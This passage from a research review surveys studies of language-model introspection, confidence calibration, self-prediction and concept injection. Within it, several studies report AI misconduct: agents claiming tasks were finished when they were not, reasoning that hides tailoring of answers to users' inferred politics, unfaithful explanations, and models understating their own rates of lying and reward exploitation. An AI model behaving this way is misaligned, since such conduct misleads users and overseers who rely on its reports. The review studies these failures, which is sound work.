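A failed test of this kind leaves open whether the explanation used the hint. The hint may have influenced the explanation by a route the experiment didn't cover, or too weakly to pass such a demanding test. The standard is still useful because it prevents overclaiming in either direction. For instance, Hao and colleagues found that patterns associated with deception were active, but this doesn't show that those patterns produced the explanations. Similarly, Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of carrying the 1 was wrong, but the tracing doesn't show that the computation behind the account had no access to the real method.

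### What an agent's log records

An AI agent is a language model combined with software, called a harness, that carries out the model's commands, returns the results and prompts it for the next step. The harness can log every command and result along with the text the model writes. Many agents also keep notes in a memory file that they can load in later sessions. An agent with such a log and memory file has an explicit record that outlasts a single conversation.

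The log is a good record of what the agent did, because ordinary software writes it as events happen. If the agent tried the same failing repair four times, the log contains all four attempts, so the agent or a person can notice the repetition. But the log records only actions and text, not the computation that led the model to choose one repair over another. Any reasons in the log are ones the model wrote, so they have all the weaknesses of written reasoning.

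A memory file is less reliable because the model selects what goes into it. Van Duijn and colleagues describe agents that reported tasks as completed when the system's state showed otherwise. Anyone who checks the system can catch such an error, but if the agent has saved the claim as a note, its next session may treat it as fact. Developers can add checks after each action, but van Duijn and colleagues note that these monitor an agent's outputs, not its internal states.

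Even a complete log can leave out the connection between a cause and a decision. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues...*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open-weight models evidence of a person's preferences, such as their politics, and then asked a question whose answer those preferences might sway. One question concerned a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees. Sometimes the evidence was in the user's message, and sometimes the same text came as the result of a tool call, which is how agents get much of their information.

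Pooled across the models, the answers followed the preference in 43% to 58% of cases, wherever the evidence came from. The researchers then measured how often the reasoning behind these answers recorded a decision to tailor them to the person, a stricter test than whether it mentioned the preference. For all 15 models, the reasoning recorded this decision less often when the evidence came from a tool. The gap ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. The reasoning also recorded the decision less often when the models had to infer the preference from raw material such as emails or browsing history than when they had a summary.

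Gema and colleagues wrote the tool calls themselves, so they did not test agents working freely. They also instructed the models to attribute relevant information to its source, which narrowed the gap on seven of the 15, but in the Qwen 3.5 models mostly by making them less open about preferences in the user's message. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning didn't reliably help. A person reading one of these transcripts could find the emails and an answer that suited their owner, but would often have to infer that the emails had led to the answer.

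## Can models judge what they know and choose a strategy accordingly?

A model that misdescribes its method may still be able to tell whether its answer is likely to be right, just as the multiplying student suspected that 1,100 was wrong before she knew which step had gone wrong. A model that can do this could recheck its answer, look something up, change its method or leave the question to someone else.

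### Calibration and sensitivity

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and accuracy. A well-calibrated person is right about 80% of the time when she says she is 80% sure. Metacognitive sensitivity is how well a person's confidence separates her right answers from her wrong ones. Researchers often measure it with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen right answer got a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. A perfect score is 1, and 0.5 is chance.

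Suppose Ann and Ben each answer ten questions and get six right. Ann says she is 60% sure every time. Ben, like a hypothetical participant in Servajean and Servajean's (2026) *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, says he is 100% sure when he is right and 99% sure when he is wrong.

| | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 60% | 60% | 0 points | 0.5 |
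| Ben | 99.6% | 60% | 39.6 points | 1 |

Ann's calibration is perfect, but her ratings don't show which four answers are wrong, so she would have to recheck everything or nothing. Ben is very overconfident, but anyone who noticed the pattern in his ratings could find all his mistakes, so he could recheck only the answers he rated at 99%. Sensitivity therefore matters more than calibration for choosing a strategy.

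The AUROC has a drawback. Someone who is better at a task also has better evidence about each answer, so her score can be higher even if she is no better at judging herself. Psychologists correct for this in tasks with two possible answers. They calculate d′, which measures how well a person tells the two cases apart, and meta-d′, which is the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the person's confidence ratings. Then they divide:

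M-ratio = meta-d′ / d′

An M-ratio of 1 means that confidence ratings reflect all the information behind the answers. Servajean and Servajean had GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral Medium judge whether sentences were positive or negative, whether they came from speech or writing, and whether they were missing a "the". Every M-ratio was above 0.5 and below 1, so the models' confidence ratings reflected much, but not all, of the available information.

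People are an imperfect standard for comparison. In Nelson and Narens's memory experiment, participants recalled only 49% of what they were sure they knew. Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, report that people and models tended to be overconfident on the same tasks, and that their confidence could distinguish right answers from wrong ones about equally well. But a survey by Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), *Metacognition in LLMs*, reports that people adjusted their confidence after seeing how they had performed, while models struggled to do so.

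*AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 models with 36 engineers, PhD students and high-school students. Even the lowest-scoring of the three human groups beat the median model on metacognition by 18.1%. However, the metacognition score combines three measures: calibration on hard questions, listing which facts in a problem were needed to solve it, and a questionnaire about one's own thinking. The result therefore doesn't show that people are 18.1% better at judging their own accuracy.

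### Two questions from 2022

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), at Anthropic, shaped much of the later research with *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. They gave multiple-choice questions with lettered options to models of up to 52 billion parameters. The largest models were well calibrated, meaning that the probabilities they assigned to the options closely matched how often those options were correct. This depended on the format, and replacing one option with "none of the above" worsened both accuracy and calibration.

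The researchers tested two kinds of judgement on open questions. In the first, the model proposed an answer and then judged whether it was true, and the researchers recorded the probability it assigned to "True", which they called P(True). Models tended to find their own answers plausible, but they judged them better after seeing several of their other attempts at the same question. In the second, the researchers trained the model to predict, from the question alone, the probability that it would answer correctly. They called this P(IK), for "I know".

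A model trained on trivia to estimate P(IK), the probability that it knows the answer, could partly predict which maths and code problems it would solve, but its estimates for those problems were poorly calibrated. P(IK) also rose, as it should, when the researchers supplied a relevant document or a useful hint. Kadavath and colleagues noted that a model might be learning how hard a question is in general rather than whether it knows the answer. The same doubt applies to much of the research since.

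P(True) is useful for deciding whether to try again, and P(IK) is useful for deciding how to begin. A model could be good at estimating P(True) but poor at estimating P(IK).

### Where a stated confidence comes from

Chatbot users usually see only the confidence a model states in words, and models are mostly overconfident when they state it. Training on human feedback may be partly responsible. Van Duijn and colleagues note that it made GPT-4's answer probabilities less well calibrated, possibly because the systems that score answers during this training rate confident ones higher.

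Token probabilities, the probabilities a model assigns to the words of its answer, often distinguish right answers from wrong ones better than the model's stated confidence does. But findings conflict, and *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) shows that which measure does better can depend on how researchers compare them, even when the answers are identical.

An overall score can also hide large differences between subjects. *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026) tested 33 models on 1,500 exam questions. One model had an AUROC of 0.712 overall, but 0.889 on applied subjects and 0.485 on natural science, where its confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. Newer and larger models don't always do better. In *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026), which based each score on only 108 questions, GPT-5 scored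 0.919, but GPT-5-nano scored 0.644, below the older GPT-4.1-nano at 0.873.

In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), of Google DeepMind, traced how a model arrives at the confidence it states. They mainly studied Gemma 3 27B, whose stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.71. The model might work out its confidence only when asked, or it might assess the answer while producing it, store the result and retrieve it later.

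The evidence favours the view that the model stores its confidence before being asked for it. Information about confidence appeared at the line break just after the answer, before anything in the text indicated that a request for a rating would follow. The researchers then took the activations at that line break from a low-confidence question and put them into a high-confidence one. The stated confidence fell, although the question and answer hadn't changed. Activations from another high-confidence question didn't lower it in this way. The stored information also predicted the stated rating better than token probabilities alone did.

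In this case, the model uses its stored computation to assess its own answer. But the researchers had supplied that answer as text in the prompt, and the cache doesn't record who wrote a text, so the model would have assessed a stranger's identical answer in the same way. Kumaran and colleagues describe the assessment as a judgment of how well the answer fits the question. It resembles the student's feeling that 1,100 seems low, which didn't require her to remember how she got that number.

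### Words on the tip of the tongue

People with a word on the tip of their tongue can't say it but know that they know it. Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Without Naming*, looked for something similar in language models. They gave six open-weight models dictionary-style definitions and counted a model as failing only if it missed the word in all 21 attempts. Then they asked the model to pick the word from four options.

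Given the definition of "unilateralism", Qwen2.5-72B answered "isolationism" all 21 times, yet it picked the correct word from a list of options regardless of their order. When told that the word began with u, it produced "unilateralism" in 20 out of 20 attempts. Across all the English failures, the models produced 61.6% of the words when given the correct first letter, 11.2% in another 20 attempts without a hint, and 4.8% when given a wrong first letter. The letter may have helped the models search for a fitting word rather than retrieve a stored one, but either way they knew more than their first answers showed.

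The models' own reports were a poor guide to whether they could recognise a word they couldn't name. When the researchers let 14 models reply that a word was on the tip of their tongue, Gemma 3 27B gave that reply 4 times on the English words and Mistral 7B gave it 1,468 times. The number of words that a model couldn't name but could recognise varied much less, from 132 to 521. Models from the same family tended to report in similar ways, so the reports seem to depend more on how developers trained a model than on what it knows. In another test, the researchers asked for a report straight after rejecting a model's wrong answer. Models were about as likely to say that a word was on the tip of their tongue when they couldn't recognise it as when they could.

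Before each attempt, the researchers also asked the model to rate from 0 to 100 how likely it was to recognise the word. These ratings predicted whether it would name the word no better than chance. Signals computed from the model did better, with AUROCs from 0.52 to 0.84. These signals included P(True), how much the 20 sampled answers varied, and a probe of the model's activations.

This is consistent with Kumaran and colleagues' results, because Gemma rated an answer it already had, whereas these models had to predict something about a word they had not yet tried to find. The computed signals may not be self-knowledge, because the other five models' failure rate on a word predicted a model's own failures better than any probe of its activations did.

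Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, asked 20 models whether they could answer particular questions. On factual questions, the models largely agreed about which were hard and differed mainly in how readily they said yes. Across all the subjects tested, the link between confidence and performance collapsed once the researchers removed the questions on which every model agreed. A sense of which questions are hard for models in general can still help a model decide how much care to take, but it is less useful for deciding whether to trust its own answer over another model's.

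### Two games that need no self-report

A model that reports its confidence inaccurately might still use it to make good choices. Animals can't report their confidence, so psychologists let them skip trials and check whether they skip the ones they would fail. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) adapted this method to test language models from early 2024 to mid-2025.

In the Delegate Game, a model sees how well a teammate did on some earlier questions. It then answers each new question itself or passes it to the teammate, aiming to maximize the team's score. Ackerman had already tested the model on the new questions in an ordinary test, so a model with a useful sense of its own knowledge should have delegated the ones it got wrong there.

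A model could delegate a question simply because it looks hard, without judging its own knowledge. Ackerman therefore controlled for the question's topic, its length and, where available, expert ratings of its difficulty and the model's own guess at how many college-educated people could answer it. Many models still delegated more of the questions they had got wrong, but the effect was weak. The strongest correlation across 17 models and four sets of questions was 0.3, where 1 would be perfect. Delegation correlated more strongly with the models' uncertainty, measured by how widely a model had spread its probabilities over the possible answers. That correlation reached almost 0.5 for the best model.

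Cues of difficulty often mattered as much or more, and models misread them. Several delegated more when the answer was a number, although they did better than average on those questions. Some were reluctant to delegate at all, even to a teammate who had got everything right. An interim report on the same research, *Metacognition and Self-Modeling in LLMs*, found that models that delegated too much or too little made much the same mistake when they had no teammate and could only answer or pass. A model can therefore register its uncertainty and still have a poor threshold for acting on it, which is a failure of control rather than of monitoring. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet and its teammate ever scored higher together than the stronger of the two would have alone, by 5.4 percentage points on one set of questions and 8.6 on another.

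The Second Chance Game tests whether a model can anticipate its own answer. The model sees a question from the earlier test and is told, truthfully or not, that it answered wrongly. It must then give a different answer without seeing its first one. To do this reliably, it has to work out what it would have said and avoid it.

Models sometimes change an answer because the wording of the prompt has changed, so Ackerman compared the results with a version in which the earlier answer had been "lost in transmission". Many models changed their answers more often when told they had been wrong, but at best about half as often as they should have. Ackerman then checked whether they were guessing at random, picking implausible options or becoming more erratic. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini passed every check on both sets of questions, though some checks could not be run on some models because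 their developers don't release token probabilities. The models that did well here were not always the ones that did well at delegating, so anticipating an answer and sensing whether it is right are probably separate skills.

Servajean and Servajean tested a simpler kind of control by telling their three models that one of the two possible answers carried a high risk if wrong. All three sensibly became more cautious about giving that answer, but a model could do this by following the warning, without checking how sure it was.

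### Choosing a method before starting

A model that senses its answer is wrong still needs other methods to try and some idea of which suits the problem, like the student in Nelson and Narens's account who has a library of ways to memorise things. In *Imagining and building wise machines*, Johnson, Karimi and colleagues divide managing strategies into three tasks: finding the information a strategy needs, choosing between strategies that conflict, and checking that the result is plausible. They think current models can do this only in rudimentary ways. For instance, models can sort maths problems by the procedure that solves them, and on easier problems they can judge whether a step went in the right direction.

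Oh and Gobet (2025), in *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)*, argue that common designs skip the first stage of good problem-solving, which is to assess the problem and choose an approach. A typical system produces an attempt immediately, then checks or refines it. They link this to a finding by Luo and colleagues that models starting with a poor approach seldom recovered, lowering performance by nearly 20%. In their proposed design, the system would first judge how hard the problem is and recall strategies that might suit it. It would then choose one, try it, evaluate the result and update its knowledge of which strategies work.

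They have not tested this design, but they point out that Flavell's original theory doesn't cover where a thinker stores the results of monitoring from one attempt to the next. Without such a store, nobody could notice that the same strategy had failed three times. A chain of thought could serve as this store for a language model, since every failed attempt stays in the text.

A system may monitor itself without a separate monitoring stage. Gemma assessed its answers although nobody had built a component to do so, and a reasoning model can compare methods in its chain of thought before using one. But models don't always assess a problem first when asked to. Moran and Whiting found that reasoning models, when asked whether they could solve a maths problem, tried to solve it. Trying is a good way to find out, but by then the model has already chosen a method and done the work.

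Training can make a model match its effort to the problem. In a 2024 method that Oh and Gobet describe, Nicolò De Sabbata and colleagues rewarded reasoning according to how much it helped, minus a charge for its length:

reward = log p(answer | question, reasoning) − log p(answer | question) − γ × number of tokens

Here p is the probability the model gives to the correct answer, and γ sets the penalty for each token. If a model already knows the answer, the first two terms are nearly equal, so the penalty for any reasoning outweighs the gain. Models trained this way wrote less on easy problems and more on hard ones. But they may have learned this by recognising what hard problems look like, and the Delegate Game shows that such cues can easily mislead.

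Models without special training are worse at managing effort. Liu and colleagues conclude from their survey that models are poor at dividing limited effort among several problems and at deciding when to persist or move on. Leading models could predict their own success better than chance, but their predictions didn't improve as they became familiar with a task, and reasoning models predicted no better than others. In one study, longer reasoning improved the answers but made models worse at telling which ones were right. Even when models had useful information about their chances of success, they often didn't act on it.

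### Switching out of habit

Reasoning models often interrupt themselves with "wait", return to an earlier step and try something else. Liu and colleagues report that such reflection is associated with more accurate answers, but they also describe models that repeat the same faulty reasoning or become more certain of a mistake by reflecting on it. Kumaran and colleagues argue that signals inside the forward pass must drive the decision to backtrack. Some signal there must make "wait" the likely next word, but the forward pass also takes the text so far as input, and two different answers in that text could be enough to prompt it.

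A model can also write "wait" out of habit. If the reasoning that earned rewards in training often included a second attempt, the model may have learned to make second attempts whether or not the first one was failing. Researchers could test this by treating each switch of method as a low confidence rating. A model that is as likely to abandon a good method as a bad one would have a sensitivity of 0.5, the level expected by chance.

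A model can switch methods at the right time without judging the method it was using. Copycat's temperature, for instance, made the program's choices more random without any record of what it had tried. A model might similarly detect that its work is going badly and try whatever method comes up next. If it were judging the method, its next choice should depend on *why* the last one failed. A student who keeps losing the carried digit in column multiplication should look for a method without carrying, while one who misread the question should reread it and keep her method. The judgement should also affect later choices, so that the first student avoids column multiplication on the next problem of the same kind.

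Fleig-Goldstein, one researcher in the survey, proposes a test that comes close to this. The experimenter changes a task's constraints partway through so that the old strategy would do worse, then looks for observable signs that the model has changed strategy and kept up its performance. A model that switched constantly would pass only if it switched to something that worked.

For now, outside software can sometimes make better use of a model's self-monitoring than the model does. Liu and colleagues describe a probe that checks a model's activations for signs that the model can't answer a question unaided. Using the probe to decide when the model should use a tool, such as a search engine, led to better decisions than letting the model decide.

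## Does a model know itself better than an outside observer does?

In Nisbett and Bellows's job-applicant experiment, strangers guessed what had influenced women's ratings about as accurately as the women themselves reported it. Researchers now make a similar comparison with language models. Model A predicts its own behaviour, and model B predicts A's behaviour after being given many examples of it. If A's predictions are more accurate, A may be using internal information that the examples don't contain. Without the comparison to B, A's accuracy would be weak evidence of self-knowledge, because a model can predict much of its behaviour from general knowledge, such as that it will answer "4" when asked for 2 + 2.

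### Predicting one's own answers

The best-known result of this kind comes from *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024). The researchers asked models to predict a property of their own response to a prompt, such as its second character. For example, if a model would complete "Near the summits of Mount" with "Fuji", the correct prediction is "u". The model had to predict without a chain of thought, and the researchers then checked each prediction against what the model wrote when given the original prompt in a separate conversation.

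At first, the models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. The researchers then trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, trained other models on the same kind of examples of that model's behaviour, and tested them all on new sets of prompts.

| Behaviour to predict | Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy | GPT-4o's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B's | 48.5% | 31.8% |
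| GPT-4o's | 36.6% | 49.4% |

Each model predicted itself better than the other model did, so a difference in general ability can't explain the result. A shortage of examples doesn't explain it either, because in a separate test GPT-4o's predictions of Llama stopped improving after about 10,000 examples, at 35.2%.

The models also got better at predicting the probabilities of their answers, even though their training examples gave only the most likely answer to each prompt. For example, if a model asked to name an animal says "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%, it should predict "a" as the second letter with 70% probability. In a test with lists of animals, self-prediction training cut the average error in Llama's predicted probabilities from 23.0 to 8.7 percentage points. Training to predict another model cut it only to 21.3.

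Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves, with some layers working out "Fuji" and later layers picking out the "u". This would explain why the models couldn't predict features of longer answers, such as the main character's name in a story they would write or whether a film review would be positive. A model can hardly compose a whole story within a single forward pass. The researchers did not look inside the models to check this explanation.

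If the explanation is right, a model finds out what it would answer by starting to answer, much as a person finds out whether she believes it will rain by considering whether it will rain. She needs no explicit record of her thinking to do this. Lindsey likewise concludes that such results show privileged access to a model's own learned abstractions, but not explicit awareness of how it processes anything. For example, a correct "u" contains no information about how the model arrived at Fuji.

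### A model and its near twin

A twin can often predict her sister's tastes better than a stranger can, because the sisters are alike. A model resembles itself more than it resembles any other model, so it might predict itself well for the same reason. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, designed a test that controls for this similarity.

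They used pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical feature, such as "The dogs bark" and "The dogs barks". A model's probabilities show which sentence it is more likely to write:

direct preference = log P(first sentence) − log P(second sentence)

The researchers also asked each model which sentence was better English, and measured how strongly it favoured one reply over the other. They compared every model's stated preferences with every model's direct preferences. The 21 open-weight models included versions of OLMo that differed only in the random numbers that training started from. If a model uses its own probabilities to answer, its stated preferences should match those probabilities better than they match the probabilities of a nearly identical model.

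On sentences where the models disagreed, stated and direct preferences correlated only weakly, never above 0.25, even within one model. Stated preferences matched direct preferences somewhat better when the two came from similar models, but coming from the same model added nothing beyond this similarity. The result was the same when the models chose between two possible next words, including in strings of random words, where no correct answer could make the models agree. It also held among the largest models.

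The questions, however, were about English, not the model. A person who says "me and him went" every day can correctly judge it to be bad grammar and still know that she talks that way. So the experiment shows that a model's grammar judgements are not reports of its own probabilities. It is weaker evidence that a model couldn't report them if asked, especially since Binder's models needed training before they could predict themselves.

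One of Binder's experiments partly answers the objection about similarity. The researchers took the GPT-4o they had trained to predict itself and trained it further on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no questions about itself. This also changed how it answered other prompts. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, its self-predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7%. Its predictions therefore fit its own behaviour better than that of a closely related model, its earlier version. This is the result we would expect if the model predicts itself by simulating its own answer, because the extra training would change the simulated answer along with the real one.

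### Self-knowledge without self-prediction training

Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, report privileged access in models that they had not trained to predict themselves. Their benchmark, Introspect-Bench, has four tasks, and the model makes its predictions without a chain of thought. In the first, it predicts a particular word of its answer. In the second, it predicts what it will conclude about an ethical dilemma after reasoning at length. In the third, it identifies which of several similar prompts led it to write a text. In the fourth, it writes clues to a secret word for a fresh copy of itself to guess. On average, the models did better on themselves than other models did on them, and a gap that large would arise by chance about 2% of the time.

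This test is easier to pass than the previous two. The outsiders had not studied the model they were predicting, and the researchers did not control for similarity. They also compared each model with the average of the others, so the best outsider could still have matched it. The clue game is also weak evidence of self-knowledge. Every model scored above 90%, and two copies with the same associations would understand each other's clues without any self-knowledge.

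On the dilemmas, GPT-5.2's predictions of its reasoned verdict were closer to that verdict than its immediate answers were. The model may have had access to its later decision, or being told that careful reasoning would follow may have led it to give a more considered answer immediately. The researchers looked for a mechanism in another model, Qwen3-32B, and found that its attention at one late layer spread more widely over the text when it was predicting its own verdict. Copying this attention pattern into the ordinary run reproduced 23.9% of the difference between the two runs' answers. This result fits either explanation. The self-prediction prompt was also longer, so the model had more text to spread its attention over.

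Explanations can be tested in a similar way, by checking whether they help someone else predict the model. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, had 18 models answer questions such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explain their answers. Another model then predicted the answer for a slightly different patient, with and without the explanation. They scored the explanations by how much of the possible improvement they delivered:

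gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If an explanation raised accuracy from 80% to 86%, the gain would be 0.06 / 0.20, or 30%. The actual gains ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations also helped more than explanations by other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger.

This result supports self-explanation more than the model's incorrect claim that it carried the 1, but it doesn't require the model to observe its own reasoning. If a model tends to treat age as important, that tendency will shape its diagnosis, its explanation and its next diagnosis. An outsider that gave the same diagnosis may have weighed the symptoms differently.

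Between 5% and 15% of the explanations, depending on the model, misled every predictor. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men rather than swerve into four women, and gave as its reason a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved into the men, so the stated principle could not fully account for its choices.

### What models say they usually do

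People often want to know how a model tends to behave, rather than a detail such as the second letter of its next answer. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested whether models can predict their own tendencies. They studied 12 model versions and nine sets of behaviours, including lying under pressure and exploiting flaws in a task's scoring. One set measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer when a user objected, across many exam subjects. Each model predicted its own rates, and the researchers correlated these predictions with its actual behaviour.

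| Source of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, shown the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model, shown the questions but asked about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| Other models' predictions about themselves, averaged | 0.35 |
| Other models' actual behaviour, averaged | 0.53 |

The models gave stable answers when asked repeatedly, so random variation doesn't explain the weak correlations. Averaging several models' predictions removes some of their individual errors, which gives the group an advantage over any single model. A fairer test compares one model's predictions with its own behaviour and with that of other models. The correlations were 0.27 and 0.25, respectively.

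Models differ enough from one another for self-knowledge to be possible. They mostly agreed on which exam subjects were hard, but on tests of whether agents follow a company's policies, nearly all the reliable variation was specific to each model. Asking a model about itself mainly made the answer more flattering. Models predicted rates of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. Frontier models showed no clear advantage in self-knowledge over smaller ones.

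A model did not predict its own behaviour better than an outside observer did, even when both had the same record of that behaviour. When a model was shown its measured rates in some situations and predicted its rates in the rest, the correlation between predicted and measured rates was 0.19. Claude Sonnet 4, as the outside observer, reached 0.28.

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) asked models what had caused particular answers. In one case, Gemma 3 27B explained a short program containing a function called randomNum(max, min). It said that randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9, although the code returns numbers from 2 to 11. The names of the inputs caused this mistake, which the model made in 26 of 30 attempts with the original names but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed them a and b.

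For thousands of such cases, the researchers knew whether a change to the prompt would change the answer. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict this for themselves and for each other. The other model did as well as the model itself. These are small models, but the result resembles one of Binder's, in which Llama 70B was 74.5% accurate at predicting whether it would give in to pressure such as "Are you sure?" and GPT-4o was 76.5% accurate at predicting the same thing about Llama.

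### When the model has an advantage

The results conflict less once they are sorted by what the model had to predict and whom it had to beat.

| What the model predicted or explained | Outsider | Did the model do better? |
|---|---|---|
| A short property of its answer (Binder and colleagues) | A different model, trained on its behaviour | Yes |
| Its words, verdicts and prompts (Naphade and colleagues) | Other models, untrained | Yes, on average |
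| Its reasons for an answer (Mayne and colleagues) | Other models that gave the same answer | Yes |
| Which sentence or next word is better (Song and colleagues) | Other models, including near twins | No |
| Its rates of behaviour across situations (Blandfort and Pawar) | Other models, untrained | Barely |
| The effect of changing a prompt (Karvonen and colleagues) | A different model, trained on the same evidence | No |

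A model's advantage over an outside observer is clearest when it can work out the answer in question while making the prediction. Blandfort and Pawar use this to explain why their result differs from Binder's. The second letter of an answer depends on something the network can compute in a single forward pass, but how often it gives in to users depends on its behaviour across many conversations, which no single pass contains. It is also hard for a model to predict the effect of a changed prompt by simulation, because it would have to compare what it does now with what it would do in a different situation.

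Training doesn't explain the pattern by itself. Binder's models needed training to show an advantage, but Karvonen and colleagues also trained theirs and found none. Size may matter at the lower end, since GPT-3.5 beat its outside observer by only 0.8 percentage points in Binder's experiment. But the larger models in the grammar study and the frontier models in *Strangers to Themselves* showed no special self-knowledge either.

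Similarity is harder to rule out because none of these studies trained two near twins on the same model's behaviour and then compared how well they predicted its short answers. If the twin did as well as the model itself, Binder's effect would be real but would come from similar weights, and access to one's own current state would add nothing.

The test most relevant to strategies is an older one by Rudolf Laine and colleagues, which Lindsey describes. They gave models situations in which two decision rules applied equally well and asked which one the model would use. All the models did only slightly better than chance. So a model may be able to predict its answer without knowing which method will produce it.

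### How much should introspection require?

Researchers who agree about these results can still disagree about whether a model introspects. Comșa and Shanahan require only that a model's self-report be accurate and causally linked to the internal state it describes. They base this definition on theories that people understand themselves with the same tools they use to understand others. The definition covers Gemini's inferences about its sampling temperature, including one it drew from a sentence it had written about elephants. They add that a model could do this reasoning in a hidden chain of thought, which would resemble a person's inner monologue.

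Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) object with an example in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*. An experimenter takes a sleeping man's temperature and shows him the thermometer when he wakes. The man correctly reports a fever, and the fever caused the reading he relied on, but he hasn't introspected. They propose a stricter definition, under which a model introspects only if it learns about its internal states by a process more reliable than any an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. On this view, introspection is valuable because people could learn things from it that they could otherwise discover only through a computationally intensive examination of the network.

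They repeated the temperature test on four models from OpenAI and Google, asking for factual, ordinary or "crazy" sentences about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game). Whatever the actual setting, the models nearly always said their temperature was high after writing a crazy sentence and low after a factual one. They were no better at judging their own temperature than another model's, and did no better than chance at either.

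This weakens the original example even under the thin definition. A model that writes a crazy sentence at a high temperature and then answers "high" is correct, but the request for a crazy sentence produced the answer, so the causal link that Comșa and Shanahan require is missing. To establish that link, an experimenter has to change only the temperature.

Temperature is a poor test of privileged access. The setting takes effect after the last layer, when the system selects a token from the network's probabilities, so no activation represents it directly and its only trace is in the chosen words. A model's failure to detect its temperature therefore reveals little about whether it can detect states that the network does compute, such as an intermediate sum. Researchers can test this more directly by changing the activations, as in concept injection.

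Under the thick definition, whether a model is introspecting also depends on what outsiders can do. If someone invented a way to read a network's activations with very little computation, a model that had been introspecting would no longer count as doing so, although nothing in it had changed. This dependence makes sense for deciding whether a self-report is useful to an overseer, but less sense in an account of what the model is doing.

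### Does introspection need someone to do it?

In *Missing the Subject*, the philosopher Daria Zakharova gives three arguments that privileged information would not be enough either, and she considers each sufficient on its own.

One is that introspection takes time and so needs a subject who persists through it. Following the philosopher Derek Parfit, she holds that a person persists through the right kind of causal connections between psychological states, such as memories and lasting beliefs. She argues that a language model has only a transcript, which it rereads at each step. Comșa and Shanahan had seen a version of this problem, in that any model can continue another model's conversation as if the earlier turns were its own. They therefore asked for the sentence and the report in a single response.

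Later tokens are connected to earlier ones through activations as well as through the transcript. These connections may be much weaker than a person's, but it isn't clear that reporting a state requires a person's kind of continuity. Zakharova acknowledges that some might allow that a subject existing for only one forward pass can introspect. Judging a strategy takes longer, because the thinker has to connect a method with its results. Information has to survive from one step to the next, but this requires much less than a lasting self.

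Her next argument is about mistaken identity. A person can be wrong about whether she is hungry or bored, but she can't sensibly think, "Someone is hungry, but is it me?" Many philosophers take this immunity to misidentification as a mark of introspection. A model that infers its temperature from a text lacks this immunity, since anyone could have written the text. This is a strong objection to the temperature example, especially because a transformer can't determine from its cache who wrote a passage. The objection applies less clearly to a report based on activations that never appeared as text.

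Mistaking someone else's work for one's own also matters less for choosing a strategy than for self-knowledge. Suppose the multiplying student finds a page of failed sums, wrongly thinks it is hers, and notices that column multiplication often leads to dropped carries. She would be wrong about herself, but could still be right to try another method. The mistake would hurt her only if she concluded that she herself was bad at carrying and avoided a method she could use well.

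Finally, Zakharova argues that self-monitoring is too common to count as introspection, even when it guides behaviour. A smart heating system tracks the temperature in every room, adjusts itself and reports to its owner's phone, and nobody thinks it introspects. She directs this argument at the philosophers François Kammerer and Keith Frankish, who define introspection as representing one's own current mental states in a way that can guide behaviour. They can reply that room temperatures aren't mental states, but she answers that the same mechanism could monitor both, so the definition doesn't identify anything special about introspection as a process.

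She is right that a feedback loop is not enough. But systems with the same form of loop can do different things depending on what they represent. The heating system registers that a room is cold but has no information about whether its heating method is bad. Metacat's trace held information about the program's failed attempts, which the program could use to try something else.

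## Can a model notice a change made to its internal states?

If a model infers its sampling temperature from its own sentences, another reader could do the same. To test whether a model can report a state that never appears in the text, researchers need to know what the state is, which is hard because activations are only numbers. In concept injection, researchers put a known state into the network without changing the text, so they know what a correct report would be and the model can't get it by reading.

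### How concept injection works

Suppose the concept is bread. Lindsey gave Claude models the prompt "Tell me about bread" and recorded the activations at one layer, on the last token before the reply. Much of this recording has nothing to do with bread, and reflects, for instance, that a user has made a request. To isolate the concept, Lindsey made the same recording for many other words and subtracted their average:

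v = activations for "Tell me about bread" − average activations for other words

In a new conversation, Lindsey added this pattern to the residual stream at the same layer:

h ← h + α × v

Here h is a token's residual stream and α is the strength of the injection. Lindsey told the model in the prompt that an experimenter could inject "thoughts" into it, then asked whether it detected one and what the thought was about. The injection began just before this question and lasted through the reply. Lindsey also ran control trials with the same prompt and no injection, because otherwise a model that always answered yes would appear to detect every injection.

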